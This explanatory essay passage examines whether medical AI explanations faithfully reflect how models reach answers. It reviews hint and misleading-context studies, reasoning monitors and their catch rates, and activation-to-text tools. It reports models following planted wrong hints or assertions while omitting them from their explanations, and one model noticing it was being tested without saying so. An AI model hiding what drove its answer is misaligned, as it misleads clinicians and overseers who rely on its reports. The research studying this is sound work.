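In other systems, a language model writes the rationale for a different model's prediction. For example, an image classifier returns "pneumonia, 87%", and the language model receives the film and the label with a request to explain them. It doesn't receive the classifier's internal calculations, so if the classifier relied on bone density, the language model can't report that. If the designer also supplies a saliency map or a list of variable weights, the language model can put these into words, but the text will be no more faithful to the classifier's calculations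 than the map or the list.

A rationale written by a separate language model can still show the clinician what a second system finds on the X-ray. It is more informative if the language model lists its findings before it receives the classifier's label, because a model that is given the label first will usually find something to support it. If the language model reports an enlarged heart and fluid around both lungs, and the classifier's label is then "pneumonia", the clinician has a reason to look again.

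### Changing the case

Researchers can't simply look up what caused a model's answer, so they test an explanation's faithfulness by changing something and running the model again. The simplest test changes one detail of the case and has four possible results.

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation mentions the new detail | It may be faithful | It may be faithful, if the detail was not decisive |
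| Explanation omits the new detail | It is probably unfaithful | The model may have overlooked the detail, or the detail may not matter |

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or swapping the patient's age or sex. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. In one question about preventing mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but the model still described the acute condition in its reasoning and chose the same drug. They conclude that the visible reasoning is "largely decorative".

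The 72.9% figure doesn't establish this, because it belongs in the bottom-right cell of the table. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models usually had no need to change their answers. An explanation also need not mention a patient's new age if age is irrelevant. And if a model overlooks an edit, an explanation that omits it is accurate about the model. A doctor reading the mountain sickness text could spot the error, because the text showed that the model had answered a different question. All 11 models were also small by current standards.

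### Planting a hint

Hint tests check for the case in the bottom-left cell, where something changes the answer but the explanation leaves it out. In early work on general-knowledge questions, from 2023 to 2025, models' explanations often left out hints that had changed their answers. Even models trained to reason at length often mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 100 medical exam questions with three leading models of 2025 in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often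 as the others.

A model might sensibly treat a line like this from its user as information, so following the hint is less worrying than failing to mention it. A doctor who read in the explanation that the model had relied on their hint could discount the answer immediately.

The largest medical test so far is *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026). It used 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and two open models. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they also recorded whether the user-visible response mentioned the misleading sentence.

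| Model | Chose the wrong answer: evidence | Chose the wrong answer: assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did, and the responses mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 left the assertion out of 87% of its responses, and 61% of those gave the asserted answer. So in about 53% of all its responses to the assertion, GPT-5.4 gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion.

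An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. In a hospital, a patient's mistaken claim is therefore probably less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis that a doctor entered in the record and others copied from note to note until it looked like an established fact.

Fabricated evidence is easier for a clinician to deal with. A response that repeats a false laboratory result counts as disclosing it, even if it presents the result as genuine, and the clinician can compare the result with the patient's record. When the model has followed an assertion and supports its answer with true findings, the clinician has nothing similar to check.

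The two open models also showed their full reasoning, which mentioned the planted sentence at least 81% of the time. The sentence could still influence the answer when the reasoning didn't mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such cases from the smallest model, cut off the reasoning at various points, and had the model continue from there with the planted sentence removed from the question. The wrong answer became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning when the planted sentence was fabricated evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was an assertion. Since the sentence was no longer in the question, the reasoning itself must have carried the influence, probably through many small choices about what to emphasise. It is unclear how much the later shift matters, because models may also settle on an answer late in ordinary cases.

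A hospital could have a second model read the working and flag suspicious cases. In the same study, a monitor given guidance on typical warning signs caught 78% of the misled answers from gpt-oss-120b and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Without that guidance, it caught 46%. The best result for any model from the visible response alone was 32%. The 78% is optimistic because the researchers developed the guidance on the same data. Even at that rate, if 20 of every 1,000 answers were misled, the monitor would raise about 65 flags, of which only 16 would be correct.

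Most hospitals couldn't use such a monitor on the leading models, because the developers withhold the models' full written reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad argue that a developer who withholds it makes a safety decision for every clinical system built on the model.

### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Afolabi and colleagues had each model tie every step of its reasoning to a phrase in the question, then blanked out those phrases one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who lost one clue would usually reach the same answer too. The result is therefore limited evidence that the models' answers didn't depend on the written steps.

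All three models became slightly less accurate after the removals, which suggests that removals harmed answers more often than they improved them. The paper reports the opposite, but it compares the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. GPT-5 started with only eight wrong answers, so correcting one or two of them produces a high rate.

Xu, Gao and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning by deleting steps, reordering them or replacing a decisive word, then had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models did no worse when they answered without writing any reasoning. But the question was still in the models' input, so they could have corrected for the edits by solving the problem again. These results show that the models could do without the written steps on exam questions, but not that they ignored those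 steps.

Models may depend less on written reasoning when the answer is easy for them, which would fit the finding in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) that correct answers often have less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. If so, a hospital can't treat a model's high accuracy as evidence that its explanations accurately describe how it works. Written reasoning may reveal more on hard problems that a model can't solve without writing down intermediate steps. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite research in which monitors worked well on such tasks.

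### Turning internal activity into text

Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, is putting more effort into reading the network's activations directly.

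One method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two copies of the model under study:

1. Record the activations, h, at some point while the model is working.
2. The first copy, V, turns these numbers into a written description.
3. The second copy, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
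4. Train both copies to make R(V(h)) as close as possible to h.

If the description left out most of the information in the activations, the second copy couldn't rebuild them. This gives the text a connection to the model's internal state that an ordinary explanation lacks. But the training doesn't directly reward truth or clarity. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a code for something other than its normal meaning, which would mislead a human reader.

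Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative with training. When the team audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this down. The team corroborated its findings with other methods. A developer auditing a medical system could look for descriptions that mention the referral note when the written explanation discusses only the X-ray.

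Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this as preliminary.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Hospitals have a more basic problem because they can't record the activations of a model they reach only through a developer's website or programming interface. They would need an open model or the developer's cooperation.

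### Can clinicians manage without faithful explanations?

There is a good case that explanations can help at the bedside even when they don't report how the model reached its answer. As Fok and Weld argue, a physician can check a visible finding whether or not the model relied on it. A faithful explanation may even be less useful if it names something the physician can't see.

Lack and colleagues add that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer won't necessarily lead anyone to reject it. They would also discourage showing users any reasons at all. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to think. Users wouldn't defer to a system for that reason alone, but many also believe that AI is more objective and capable than they are, and together these beliefs lead them to replace their own judgement with the system's. Lack and colleagues cite a study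 in which some participants responded to an explanation that contradicted known medical facts by saying that "the model must know something I don't".

Their paper is a conceptual argument with no new experiment. The mechanism is believable, especially for lay people, but a ban would have drawbacks. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain answer, although there was no sign that they caught more of GPT-4's errors. Hiding the reasoning would also have hidden the mistake about mountain sickness. A hospital could instead show clinicians a short list of checkable findings and keep the full reasoning for people who investigate errors.

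The checkable findings help only if clinicians check them. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. Clinicians have stronger reasons to check than people searching the web, but they have less time.

One reason faithfulness matters is that a list of true findings can hide where the AI's diagnosis came from. Suppose two diagnoses are possible, the physician is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right in 90% of cases (0.56 / 0.62). If the AI has simply repeated the diagnosis in the physician's note, the figure stays at 70%. The explanation may look the same in both cases, so the physician would feel reassured without knowing that the AI had only repeated their own opinion.

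A faithful explanation would reveal that the physician's diagnosis influenced the model's answer, but a hospital can also prevent this by withholding the diagnosis until the model has answered. This kind of precaution works only for influences someone has thought of. A model may also respond to the word "portable" printed on X-rays taken at the bedside, because the sickest patients tend to be X-rayed there. Its explanations could accurately describe haze on every film without mentioning the word.

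No physician could find this shortcut from one patient, but an auditor with access to the system could. They might erase the word from 500 bedside films and run the model again. If 60 answers changed, the word had influenced at least 12% of the answers, whether or not the explanations mentioned it. The auditor doesn't need faithful explanations to run this test, but must first suspect the word. Faithful explanations, or reliable descriptions of the model's activations, would be most valuable for helping auditors decide what to test.

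Mattioli and Pelillo argue that physicians, patients and institutions need different things from an explanation, and that a plausible explanation can create misplaced confidence if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The separate tasks within oversight also need different things from an explanation.

| Task | Who does it | What the task requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow or override advice on one patient | Clinician | Checkable facts that help separate right advice from wrong |
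| Treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion | Clinician | Assurance that the model did not copy the clinician's view |
| Tell a patient what role the AI played | Clinician or hospital | A faithful account, or an admission that none is available |
| Look for shortcuts before purchase | Hospital or regulator | Tests on altered cases, with faithful explanations as a source of ideas |
| Find out why the system made a harmful error | Hospital, developer or regulator | The exact input, the model version and the full reasoning |

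The legal duties described earlier could lead people to confuse these tasks. A developer could present a fluent rationale as the "basis" of a recommendation under the US independent-review test, and the rationale might well help a doctor check the recommendation. But if a hospital gave the same text to a patient who asked about the AI's role under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the patient could get a false account of how the decision was made.

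Investigations after an error need the most detailed records. Suppose a language model misses a patient's heart failure because an old note wrongly listed pneumonia as confirmed. If the hospital stored only the model's response, investigators may find a sensible discussion of haze that doesn't mention the note. With the exact input and the same model version, they can delete the note, rerun the case several times and see whether the diagnosis changes.
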